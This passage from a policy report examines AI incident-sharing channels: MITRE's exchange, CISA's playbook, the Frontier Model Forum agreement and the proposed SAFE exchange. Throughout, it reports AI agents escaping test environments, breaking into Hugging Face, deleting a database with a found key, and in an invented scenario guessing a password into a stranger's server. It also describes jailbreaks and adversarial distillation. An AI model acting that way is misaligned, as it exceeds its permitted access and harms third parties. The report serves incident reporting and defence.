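The choice between the two amber labels affects whom CISA can warn. Suppose a frontier developer discovers that someone has tried to steal a model's weights with a new method. If it labels the report AMBER+STRICT, CISA's analysts can study the method but cannot warn other developers. Plain AMBER would let them do so, because the protocol counts the organisations that a national agency serves among its clients. An employee who picks the stricter label to be safe could delay a warning until CISA gets the developer's permission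 to share more widely.

The developer can avoid this by splitting its report. It might mark its own name and the details of its systems AMBER+STRICT, and the attacker's internet addresses GREEN so that other companies can block them. If CISA later wanted to publish a general warning, it would ask the developer to approve a version labelled CLEAR, the label CISA gave its own fact sheet.

TLP labels govern only how widely recipients may share a report. They do not hide who wrote it. Every recipient of a document marked RED may know which company it concerns, so de-identification is a separate step. The labels also do not limit how recipients use the information themselves, so an official who may read a report can act on it without breaking any TLP rule. The labels are not laws, and any legal protection comes from elsewhere. A recipient who ignores a label risks losing the sender's trust and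 future reports.

### The centre that had not opened

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Many industries have ISACs, including water, healthcare and finance (FS-ISAC). Organisations send information about threats to their industry's ISAC, which analyses it and alerts the others. Industry members, rather than the government, usually run ISACs.

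The plan put the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, in charge of the AI-ISAC. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would help. The AI-ISAC was meant to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure, according to the news site Cybersecurity Dive. Its members might therefore include power companies and hospitals as well as AI developers.

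In February 2026 the centre was still being planned. Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said that officials and companies were discussing how to bring together the right people without duplicating what the private sector already had (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). Duplication is a reasonable worry, since companies could already send much of this information to MITRE, CISA or their own industry's ISAC. OODA Loop's *AI cybersecurity sharing hub under review as policy talks continue* reported that the government had given no timeline.

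In early December 2026, there was still no public sign that the AI-ISAC had launched. It had no known members, and no known operator other than the department meant to lead it.

In July 2026 the White House announced another group, which would bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group's work overlaps with what the AI-ISAC was intended to do, and could make a separate centre seem less urgent.

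CISA has had a smaller part in some of the later work. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported on 5 October that CISA was missing from a new White House task force on AI security. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was still missing four weeks later, and that experts warned its absence could hamper the task force's work with operators of critical infrastructure. CISA did help write the October 2026 practices on control incidents, but a company deciding where to send a sensitive report might reasonably wonder which part of the government was in charge.

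On 12 November the task force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, while the 2015 law that protects companies sharing cybersecurity information was close to expiring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Homeland Security had created a new council for discussing threats to infrastructure, but it lacked its predecessor's liability protection, as Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains. If the AI-ISAC also opened without that protection, companies would probably hesitate to share their own failures through it.

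### How much the channels are used

No public figures show how many incident reports MITRE's exchange has received, how many it has sent to members of its trusted community, or how many organisations belong to that community. Liaghati and Baker wrote that more than 150 organisations were engaged in ATLAS, but that count includes those that only use the public catalogue. Their slides also showed a dashboard of incident trends, labelled as a concept.

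MITRE planned to do more with the exchange. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) lists faster incident sharing as one of four goals for 2025. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* counts 17 members in the Secure AI project, which it calls the centre's largest ever, and invites readers to take part in the exchange.

The exchange's publicly visible results are in ATLAS. In September 2025 the catalogue held 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and MITRE credited one new case study to a user's submission. According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), the phase of Secure AI that ended in April 2026 helped add or update more than 20 case studies and more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE had also switched to monthly updates and produced its first Rapid Response Report, a quick analysis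 of a new AI security incident. Cunningham and Dotter do not say how many case studies began as confidential reports. Many ATLAS case studies come from published research, so the catalogue's growth is weak evidence that companies are using the exchange.

CISA has also not published how many AI reports it has received under the playbook or how many warnings resulted. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a detailed list of warnings could reveal who had been attacked, but a yearly total would identify nobody. NASA has long published such a total for aviation.

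| | MITRE's exchange | CISA's playbook | AI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Launched October 2024 | Published January 2025 | No public sign of a launch |
| Custodian | MITRE | CISA | Homeland Security would lead |
| Who takes part | Anyone can submit; approved organisations receive reports | JCDC members and other organisations | No known members |
| Number of recipients | No public figure | No public figure for AI reports | None known |
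| Reports received | No public figure | No public figure | None known |
| Public output | ATLAS updates and case studies; a Rapid Response Report | The playbook and fact sheet; no public list of resulting warnings | None known |

The public AI Incident Database had collected 6,173 reports by May 2026. Several reports can be news articles about the same event, so the total doesn't show how many companies would report in confidence. Outsiders can read the reports and see that people use the database, but they cannot yet judge whether MITRE's promise of useful data in return for reports has attracted many companies.

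### Misbehaviour without an attacker

MITRE and CISA both started from computer security, where the usual problem is a person trying to break into a system. An AI agent can cause trouble without an outside attacker, as happened with Anthropic's visa applications and the deleted PocketOS database.

MITRE's exchange is formally open to such cases. Its launch announcement covers "attacks or accidents", and Sundar refers to attacks and failures. But most of the exchange is designed for attacks. The form collects information about the attacker, ATLAS classifies what attackers do, and Liaghati told IT Brew that the exchange responded to a need for data on how AI systems are being "attacked in the wild". Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes it as a place for companies to report malicious acts, such as tampering with a model.

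PocketOS could therefore probably have reported the deletion of its database as an accident. It would have had no attacker to describe, and would have had to put the most useful details, such as the agent's instructions and the key the agent found in an unrelated file, in any free-text fields the form had.

ATLAS might still help somewhat, because it catalogues actions, and an agent acting on its own can take some of the same actions as an attacker, such as using credentials it was never meant to have. A security team could use the catalogue to describe what the agent did and perhaps to block the same action next time. The catalogue is much less useful for explaining why the agent did it. The cause may be how the developer trained the model or how the user worded the task, and a defence against hackers won't correct either.

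CISA's playbook is narrower. It defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, a system that depends on it, or the information they store. That wording does not mention an attacker, so a company could argue that an agent's unauthorised deletion qualifies. But *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), by a NIST computer scientist, explains that the working definition NIST shares with the playbook covers AI as the "victim or target". The visa applications would not qualify, because nobody endangered the model and the model did not compromise the State Department's systems.

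The Hugging Face breach does not fit neatly into these categories. Hugging Face could have reported it to CISA as an ordinary intrusion, whoever or whatever was responsible. But OpenAI had the details that other AI developers most needed: how it had set up the test, which safeguards it had switched off, and how the agents escaped. The playbook's checklist would have prompted OpenAI for the wrong information, because the company's models were the source of the attack, not the target.

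The US agencies' definition of a control incident has almost the opposite scope, because it excludes agents that an attacker has tricked. Together, the two approaches cover events with and without an attacker, but a company may not know at first which kind it has. If an agent starts copying files to an outside server, its operator may need days to find out whether a hidden instruction on a web page caused it. A custodian that accepted reports of only one kind of event would have to turn some reports away when a quick warning would help most.

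NIST has acknowledged the gap. Its *AI Incident Management* describes two separate lines of work that NIST proposed at a workshop in May 2026. One would update existing cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI. The other would produce recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm to national security and public safety. NIST described a new class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk", and invited speakers to the workshop from MITRE, the AI Incident Database and the Frontier Model Forum.

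Keeping the two lines of work apart makes some sense, since security teams know how to remove an intruder but may not know how to correct a model. But reporters could then have to decide which guidance applies before they understand what happened. The engineer in the hospital example knows only that an agent tried to delete the appointments database. MITRE might accept her report if her employer agreed to share it, but most of the members who received it would be security teams looking for signs of an attacker, and the log contains none.

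## Information sharing among frontier developers

Frontier developers know more than anyone else about how their models misbehave. In March 2025, six of them signed a private agreement to share information with one another about risks from the most advanced models. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. They have since used the agreement, but its text is not public and outsiders cannot tell how much they share.

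### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out the terms of the agreement with its members' technical experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They had to settle what the agreement would cover and what legal protection companies needed before exchanging sensitive information with competitors. In the meantime, the Forum practised with material that members were already publishing. It made sure that researchers at other member companies knew about several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards) published by Anthropic, and about OpenAI's reports on threats it had detected.

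Sharing is voluntary, and the information must fit one of three categories. The definitions in this table come from the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, and the examples are hypothetical.

| Category | What it covers | What a member might share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | A jailbreak that gets a model to help attack a power grid |
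| Threats | Attempts to access or manipulate a model without authorisation | Internet addresses used by a group trying to steal a model's weights |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | A test showing that an unreleased model gives expert help with a biological weapon |

The categories mostly describe flaws and attackers, not incidents or near misses. After an incident, a member could share the jailbreak that someone used. But Anthropic's case, in which a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications without any attacker, is hard to classify. The Forum lists "model autonomy" among its capabilities of concern, but these applications hardly suggest large-scale harm.

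The agreement also limits how recipients can use the information, which the Traffic Light Protocol does not. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. A company that receives a competitor's jailbreak can test its own models against it, improve its safeguards, or plan a response to such an attack. Presumably it cannot use the jailbreak to advertise its own model as safer. Passing the information to a government is not on the list, so it is unclear what a member may do if a competitor's disclosure alarms it.

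### Sharing, reporting and response

In the same brief, published in May 2026, the Forum separates three activities that people often treat as one.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | Immediately after someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
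| Parties | Companies, researchers, governments | Companies and regulators or oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |

A jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, shows how one event can call for all three. Amazon researchers testing the model found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards and promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. The government then sent Anthropic an export control letter, and Fable 5 became unavailable within days of its launch. Anthropic updated the safeguards and later re-released the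 model.

Amazon's message to Anthropic was information sharing, and Anthropic's work on the safeguards was incident response. Jassy's call was the closest thing to an incident report, although the treasury secretary is not an obvious recipient for one. Anthropic needed to know exactly how the jailbreak worked, officials needed to know how dangerous it was, and other developers needed to know whether it worked on their models. Published accounts do not show whether Amazon told the other developers through the Forum.

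The seriousness of Amazon's findings was disputed. Anthropic showed them to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government's response seemed "way out of line". She thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

The Forum uses its distinction to argue for narrow reporting duties. It thinks voluntary sharing suits near misses and other less serious events better than formal reporting does. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. Both points are reasonable, but companies would then share near misses mainly with each other, and governments would miss some of the early warnings that Arnold and Llerena want them to receive.

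### What the members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information in the three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use prompts", requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. By May the Forum was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

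Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described the exchange to a House subcommittee on 4 June. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating entirely new ones. He also wanted channels to focus on information recipients can act on, so that important warnings do not get lost.

None of these accounts describes a particular flaw that one member reported and another fixed, or gives a number. Meserole called the arrangement a "voluntary information sharing side agreement", which suggests that nobody has to share anything. But the Forum has not published the agreement, so several basic points remain unknown:

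- whether a member that shares nothing still receives what others share
- how soon a member should warn the others about an urgent danger
- what happens to a member that uses a competitor's information commercially
- how many items the members have exchanged, and how many came from each

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) ask members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. Both work for AI safety organisations, and Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release. The request to publish seems easy to meet, since a yearly total for six companies would reveal little about any one of them. The companies may already share a great deal, but the public evidence does little to show whether they have exchanged many jailbreaks or only a handful.

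No independent party vouches for the exchange either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company, and operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year. That revenue had to support the Forum's work on biological risks, cybersecurity and safety standards as well as the exchange.

### Information about copied models

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were also sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors. In *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the effort as a plan the companies had announced and welcomed it as a first step.

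In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses "adversarial" for distillation by malicious outsiders, who often hide their activity and break the developer's terms of use. In one method, they ask a model to solve difficult science problems and write out its reasoning, then collect the problems, answers and reasoning in bulk to train another model.

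A single request from someone trying to copy a model may look like a student's homework question, so a developer has to notice a pattern across many requests. If the developer blocks the copier, they can move to a competitor's model. Companies that share what they find could recognise the same copier sooner.

The safety argument is that a copy can acquire the original model's capabilities without its safeguards. Meserole adds that if the copier releases the model openly, criminals can use it without safeguards stopping them. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS points to possible military uses and considers the industry's own defences necessary but insufficient.

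The companies also have a lot of money at stake. US officials have estimated that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that people largely accept distillation by researchers who are not trying to build a commercial competitor. By that standard, whether copying is acceptable depends more on competition than on danger.

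The sharing therefore probably serves both safety and commercial purposes, which do not always coincide. A competitor that copied a model and gave the copy equally good safeguards would still break the terms of use and take customers, but much of the Forum's safety argument would no longer apply. A hobbyist who released an unsafe copy for free might cost the developer little and create more danger. The agreement permits only uses related to safety and security, but outsiders cannot check whether members apply that rule to copying.

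Mistakes would also spread. The Forum acknowledges that every method it describes has harmless uses, which makes copiers hard to identify. If three companies act on the same mistaken suspicion, a legitimate researcher could lose access to all three companies' models.

### The case for a closed group

The Forum argues that companies share less when they fear that a regulator, a court or a competitor will use the information against them. A small group can reduce this fear by agreeing in advance on who receives the information and what they may do with it. Its members also have the expertise to use what they receive. The Forum says the narrow categories let it bring together the teams that build defences against these risks. A team that has just blocked a jailbreak can explain the fix to people with the same problem.

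Speed is another advantage, though there is little evidence for it. Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than setting up new institutions. An exchange can probably be started faster this way, but the Forum has not published how quickly warnings reach its members.

The Fable 5 episode complicates the argument from trust, because Amazon's discovery of a jailbreak led to government action against Anthropic, another member. Amazon found the jailbreak through its own tests, so the agreement may not have restricted what it told officials. Still, the episode may make companies more reluctant to show their flaws to five competitors.

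### The case against

Several leading developers are not members of the Forum, including Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave all five lower overall grades than any Forum member it assessed. Their grades ranged from D- to F, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta received between C+ and D+. If the grades are roughly right, the companies that most need advice about safeguards do not receive it from the Forum.

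The Forum has reasons to be careful about which details it shares with non-members, but they don't justify withholding every warning. It could argue that it admits only companies with a record of safety work, and that a careless recipient might leak a jailbreak. Members would also be unlikely to tell DeepSeek how they detect copying, since OpenAI and Anthropic have accused it of copying them. In February 2026, the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers, but it has not announced that such a pilot has begun. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would have open membership.

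Researchers outside the companies cannot use the channel either, although they find many of the flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for some jailbreaks, but the researchers must sign confidentiality agreements that may stop them from warning other developers. Forum members could pass those findings on to each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent clearinghouse that notifies every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, then helps the researcher publish after a limited period. It could work alongside the Forum, which would remain useful for discoveries that companies make themselves.

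Antitrust law also complicates sharing. A company that tells competitors what an unreleased model can do may help them tackle a danger, but it also gives them valuable information about its next product. Competitors could misuse such exchanges to coordinate when they release models or whom they serve. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation. Companies that are unsure of the law may leave out useful details.

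Finally, the public learns little from a private exchange. NASA publishes lessons from pilots' reports, and MITRE adds new attacks to its public catalogue, but the Forum has not published an account of any flaw that members disclosed to each other. It does publish general guidance on safety practices, and says that some of its tools are too sensitive to release. It has proposed tiers for deciding how widely to share information about biological risks.

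Secrecy makes most sense for working jailbreaks and clues about attackers. Even there its value is limited, because research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. There is less reason to keep secret the lessons about how agents escape from test environments. Any organisation that runs agents could use these lessons to tighten its controls, and a company could often describe the mistake without giving attackers instructions.

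### After the breakouts of summer 2026

ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) recounts troubling events that other AI companies revealed in the months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. These events do not seem to have changed the Frontier Model Forum's role. In its slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Forum stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting", and it has not announced any change since. As of 10 September, the Forum's *Publications* listed nothing about the breakouts and no update on information sharing after May. Members may have discussed the breakouts privately, but no public account shows whether OpenAI warned the others about the irregular activity it had detected in May.

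The Frontier Model Forum's main new contribution that autumn, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, presents a way to rate how serious jailbreaks are. The rating combines scores for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Forum invites comments on the framework until 21 December 2026.

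Anthropic had published a similar draft scale after the Fable 5 episode, developed with partners outside the Forum's framework. Its examples show why ratings change over time. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021, would have been serious if no other tool could find the flaw at the time. Today it would score zero because ordinary security scanners detect the flaw. A shared scale might have helped Amazon, Anthropic and the White House discuss the danger of the Fable 5 jailbreak in the same terms. It would not help anyone rate an agent that leaves its test environment without a jailbreak.

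Three of the Forum's founders reportedly want a different organisation to set rules for incident reporting. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a report by The Information that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They based the plan on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models before release and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration, and they now plan to proceed without it. Nobody has yet explained how the authority would enforce its standards, or whether it would receive incident reports itself.

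## The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed system in which organisations would confidentially report incidents involving AI agents so that others could learn from them. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and their customers, published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026 with the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. SAFE would admit many more kinds of organisation than the Frontier Model Forum and require members to report certain events by fixed deadlines. It was still a draft in early September, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance.

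### Who wrote the draft

The chipmaker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance began with about two dozen members and passed 120 in its first eight days. Most of its work is on open-source tools for defending AI systems. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and the software company Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE. OpenAI did not help write it.

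The draft is modeled on aviation. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as proof that safety-critical industries benefit from sharing information. Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, made the same comparison in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, and added that an agent's harness could serve as its flight recorder. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, so it can record everything the agent does. Boitano wants cybersecurity experts to examine these records after an accident and work out which controls the industry needs.

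Accident investigators such as the NTSB use flight recorders, while ASRS relies on pilots' own accounts and does not protect reports of accidents. SAFE combines the two approaches by promising confidentiality, as ASRS does, while asking for the kind of evidence an investigator would want. Pilots choose what to tell NASA, but an agent's complete records may reveal much that its operator would prefer to leave out.

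THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists the groups that could join:

- developers of AI models, and organisations that deploy them
- business customers
- independent security researchers
- operators of critical infrastructure
- companies that provide cloud computing, hosting, tools or evaluations
- government bodies and standards organisations

Government agencies would take part only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation writes that no single company or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings, and that the same process should apply to open and proprietary AI systems.

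### What members would have to report

Joining SAFE would be voluntary, but members would agree to report an incident if an AI system does any of the following, according to Axios:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- continues to probe a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so

Members would also report certain near misses. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that a member must report an incident even if someone believed the environment was simulated. Anthropic had disclosed an example at the end of July. Three of its models had attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

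These triggers are easier to apply than California's definition of a critical safety incident. The Hugging Face breach would clearly meet the first one, and OpenAI would not have had to decide whether its agents had been deceptive or had increased a catastrophic risk. The triggers also describe what an AI system did, regardless of who caused it, so a member could report an incident before finding its cause. An agent that broke into a company because of a hidden instruction on a web page would seem to qualify, although US agencies would not call that a control incident.

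The triggers fit other kinds of misbehaviour less well. Anthropic's visa applications may not count as unauthorised access, because the model submitted them through a public website. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a working key, and the data belonged to the company it worked for. Harm such as discrimination by tenant-screening software falls outside all three triggers, because SAFE is mainly a security project.

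In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who supports the exchange, says near misses would have the "highest value" because nobody publishes cases in which an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it. Like Wei and Heim, he thinks the usual channels for software vulnerabilities are poorly suited to AI failures.

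### The evidence to keep

After an incident, members would preserve detailed records. THE Journal lists prompts, traces of the agent's steps, tool calls, logs, configurations, the versions of the model and its safeguards, and the outside services the system depended on. Members would also keep the agent's identity and credentials, any human approvals, and a complete timeline. These records would cover the details of the PocketOS deletion that the OECD's form leaves out.

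Such records can also show that an agent was responsible for an incident. Justin Philip Flores, in a reader comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, describes an incident in which a firewall caught an Alibaba agent called ROME. The team training the agent first took the event for an ordinary security problem and traced it to ROME only after comparing timestamps in the firewall and training records.

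Keeping this much information seems practical for a large company. Uber has given the alliance a tool that reconstructs the chain of events behind an agent's actions, and SiliconANGLE reports that Uber runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. A smaller company might not record its agents' actions so thoroughly, and a company with poor records may never discover that one of the triggers has occurred. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), an unsigned commentary, goes further and argues that the evidence list determines which incidents "exist" for the institution. That overstates the point, since the triggers decide what members must report.

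### An invented incident, from discovery to day 90

Suppose a company that runs payroll for other businesses uses an AI agent to look for security weaknesses in a test copy of its service. The list of internet addresses that the agent may attack is out of date, and one address on it now belongs to a furniture shop. The agent guesses a password, logs in to the shop's server and leaves a file there containing real salary records from two of the payroll company's clients.

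At 9 a.m. on a Thursday, an engineer notices repeated mentions of sofas from the server. She suspects a mistake but lets the agent continue for an hour while she checks, by which point the incident meets all three triggers.

The table applies the August draft's deadlines as reported by Axios, Cybersecurity Dive and TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*. It assumes that every period starts when the engineer first becomes suspicious.

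| Deadline | What the member must do | The payroll company |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Notify affected organisations | Tells the shop on Thursday which server the agent entered and what it left there |
| 72 hours | Notify customers whose data may have been exposed | Tells its two clients by Sunday morning |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report | Reports by the following Wednesday |
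| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | Explains publicly that an outdated list sent its agent into another company's server |
| 90 days | Give an update on remediation | Describes how it now checks addresses and stops its agents |

The first two deadlines protect people who may need to act quickly. The shop can change its password and delete the file, and the clients can warn their staff. By Wednesday the payroll company should be able to describe what happened, though it may not yet know why the agent continued when the server clearly belonged to a shop.

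SAFE would then review the whole system, including the model, its safeguards and tools, the people supervising it, and the company's suppliers. One proposed question is whether a partner, such as a cloud provider, had invalidated a control that the member relied on. This might have happened here if the payroll company's hosting provider had given the old address to a new customer.

THE Journal reports several controls that SAFE might recommend against unintended access to real systems, but not all of them would have helped the payroll company. A list of permitted targets would have failed because the company's existing list was wrong. Blocking all outgoing connections except approved ones would also have failed if the company had approved the addresses on that list. An independent check that the test was isolated from the outside world could have revealed the error beforehand. Automatically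 stopping the agent whenever its permitted scope became uncertain would have prevented an hour of further intrusion.

If SAFE received several similar reports, it could publish a test for outdated addresses that any company could run before starting an agent. It could also publish model configurations, policies that software can apply automatically, rules for detecting such intrusions, and advice on responding to incidents.

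If the agent had failed to guess the password, the shop would probably never have noticed, and the payroll company might have quietly corrected its list. Krell hopes SAFE would bring events like this to light, but they are also the easiest kind to leave unreported.

### How SAFE differs from ASRS

| | ASRS | SAFE, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian | NASA, a public agency that cannot punish pilots | The alliance, which the Linux Foundation has governed since September |
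| Who reports | Individuals, voluntarily | Members, which agree to report certain events |
| Protection from penalties | No fine or suspension for many inadvertent violations reported within ten days | None |
| De-identification | NASA returns the strip with the reporter's name and deletes other identifying details | A design principle, not yet put into practice |
| Publication | NASA publishes de-identified reports and a monthly bulletin | Members publish preliminary reports; SAFE may publish recommendations |

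Pilots gain protection by reporting within ten days, whereas SAFE members would simply be required to report within four business days. In return, members would get access to what SAFE learns from everyone, but a member that reported nothing might benefit almost as much.

Confidentiality would also protect members less in SAFE than it protects pilots in NASA's system. NASA can hide a pilot's identity from almost everyone, but a SAFE member would have to contact the organisations its agent had harmed. In the example, the furniture shop and two clients would know about the incident before SAFE did, and any of them could tell a journalist or a lawyer. Removing the payroll company's name from the confidential report would still stop other members from learning it from the report, at least until the company published its own account.

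As with MITRE's exchange, an engineer at a member company would presumably need her employer's approval to use the channel. Independent researchers could join, but they rarely have access to a company's internal records.

### The missing legal protection

SAFE offers companies no safe harbour, and a private alliance could not stop a regulator from fining them. According to TinyFish, the draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The commentary warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records a member preserved to help others learn. In the example, the shop could sue the payroll company and ask for the agent's full trace, which would show that the engineer let it run for an hour after she became suspicious.

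Companies often have to keep evidence once they expect a lawsuit, so SAFE would not create all of this risk. But it would add a written analysis of what went wrong, prepared within days, and would apply to near misses that nobody outside the company knew about.

The alliance is relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of exchanging information about threats. Julien Soriano, NVIDIA's deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people "want to share", but the proposal had not yet required anyone to report anything. Threat information also usually describes an attacker, so the company sharing it appears as a victim or a bystander, whereas SAFE would ask a company to describe how its own agent attacked someone else.

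Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the kind of immunity pilots get, especially after a summer of escapes. He also points out that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without waiting for a pilot's report, whereas the public learned about the AI breaches only when companies chose to disclose them. He asks what SAFE could offer without that visibility. Gabriel Accascina, who wrote the article, replied that it would at least provide "a common system of record, rather than no system at all".

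The victims of an agent can report some of the activity that the company running it has missed. If SAFE had existed when Hugging Face detected its intruder, Hugging Face could have warned the other members that an unknown agent was breaking into servers, and a member running such an agent might have checked its own tests. This would not work for an agent that did no noticeable damage, like the one that failed to guess the shop's password.

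### Publishing within 30 days

The deadline for a public report could make members less candid in their confidential ones. The payroll company's lawyers would know on Wednesday that the company was due to publish its own account within the month. Any important difference between the two reports could embarrass the company or help someone who sued it, so the safest course would be to tell SAFE only what the company was prepared to publish.

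The draft makes the deadline "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. This reduces the pressure on members, but a broad reading of "legal" would let a company delay publication for as long as anyone might sue. The deadline would then mainly affect companies that were already willing to be open.

Early publication could help other companies, which may be running tests with the same mistake and would get little use from a vague warning three months later. Complete secrecy is unlikely anyway, because the affected organisations already know what happened. SAFE could meet most of the need for early warning by publishing a short, de-identified account itself, as NASA does, and letting members decide when to attach their names.

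### Accascina's case for public lessons

Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot, once reported himself to ASRS. Another radio call had drowned out part of an air traffic controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter controlled airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. He writes that he trusted NASA with the mistake because it was a public institution with no interest in blaming anyone.

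He thinks that the comparison with ASRS is sound but that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. SAFE's participants would run it, governments could only observe, and the draft gives no role to any international public institution. He expects SAFE to influence how people define and classify AI incidents, and worries that companies from the leading AI markets would build their own concerns into it.

Accascina's precedent is ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses and domain names. The US government began the process that created it in 1998, with the private sector in charge. Accascina, who contributed to the government's paper, thinks that private leadership made ICANN fast and competent, but that its founders wrongly assumed they could add international legitimacy later. He says gaining that legitimacy took until 2016. He therefore wants participants from a range of countries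 to have equal access to SAFE's trial phase, before its categories and working habits become fixed.

Accascina is also concerned that a company might withhold a lesson to protect its reputation and call this a safety measure. He proposes a default of "reports confidential, lessons public". Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The organisation involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it could not decide alone whether publication was safe. Without these limits, developers outside SAFE would keep making mistakes that its members already understood.

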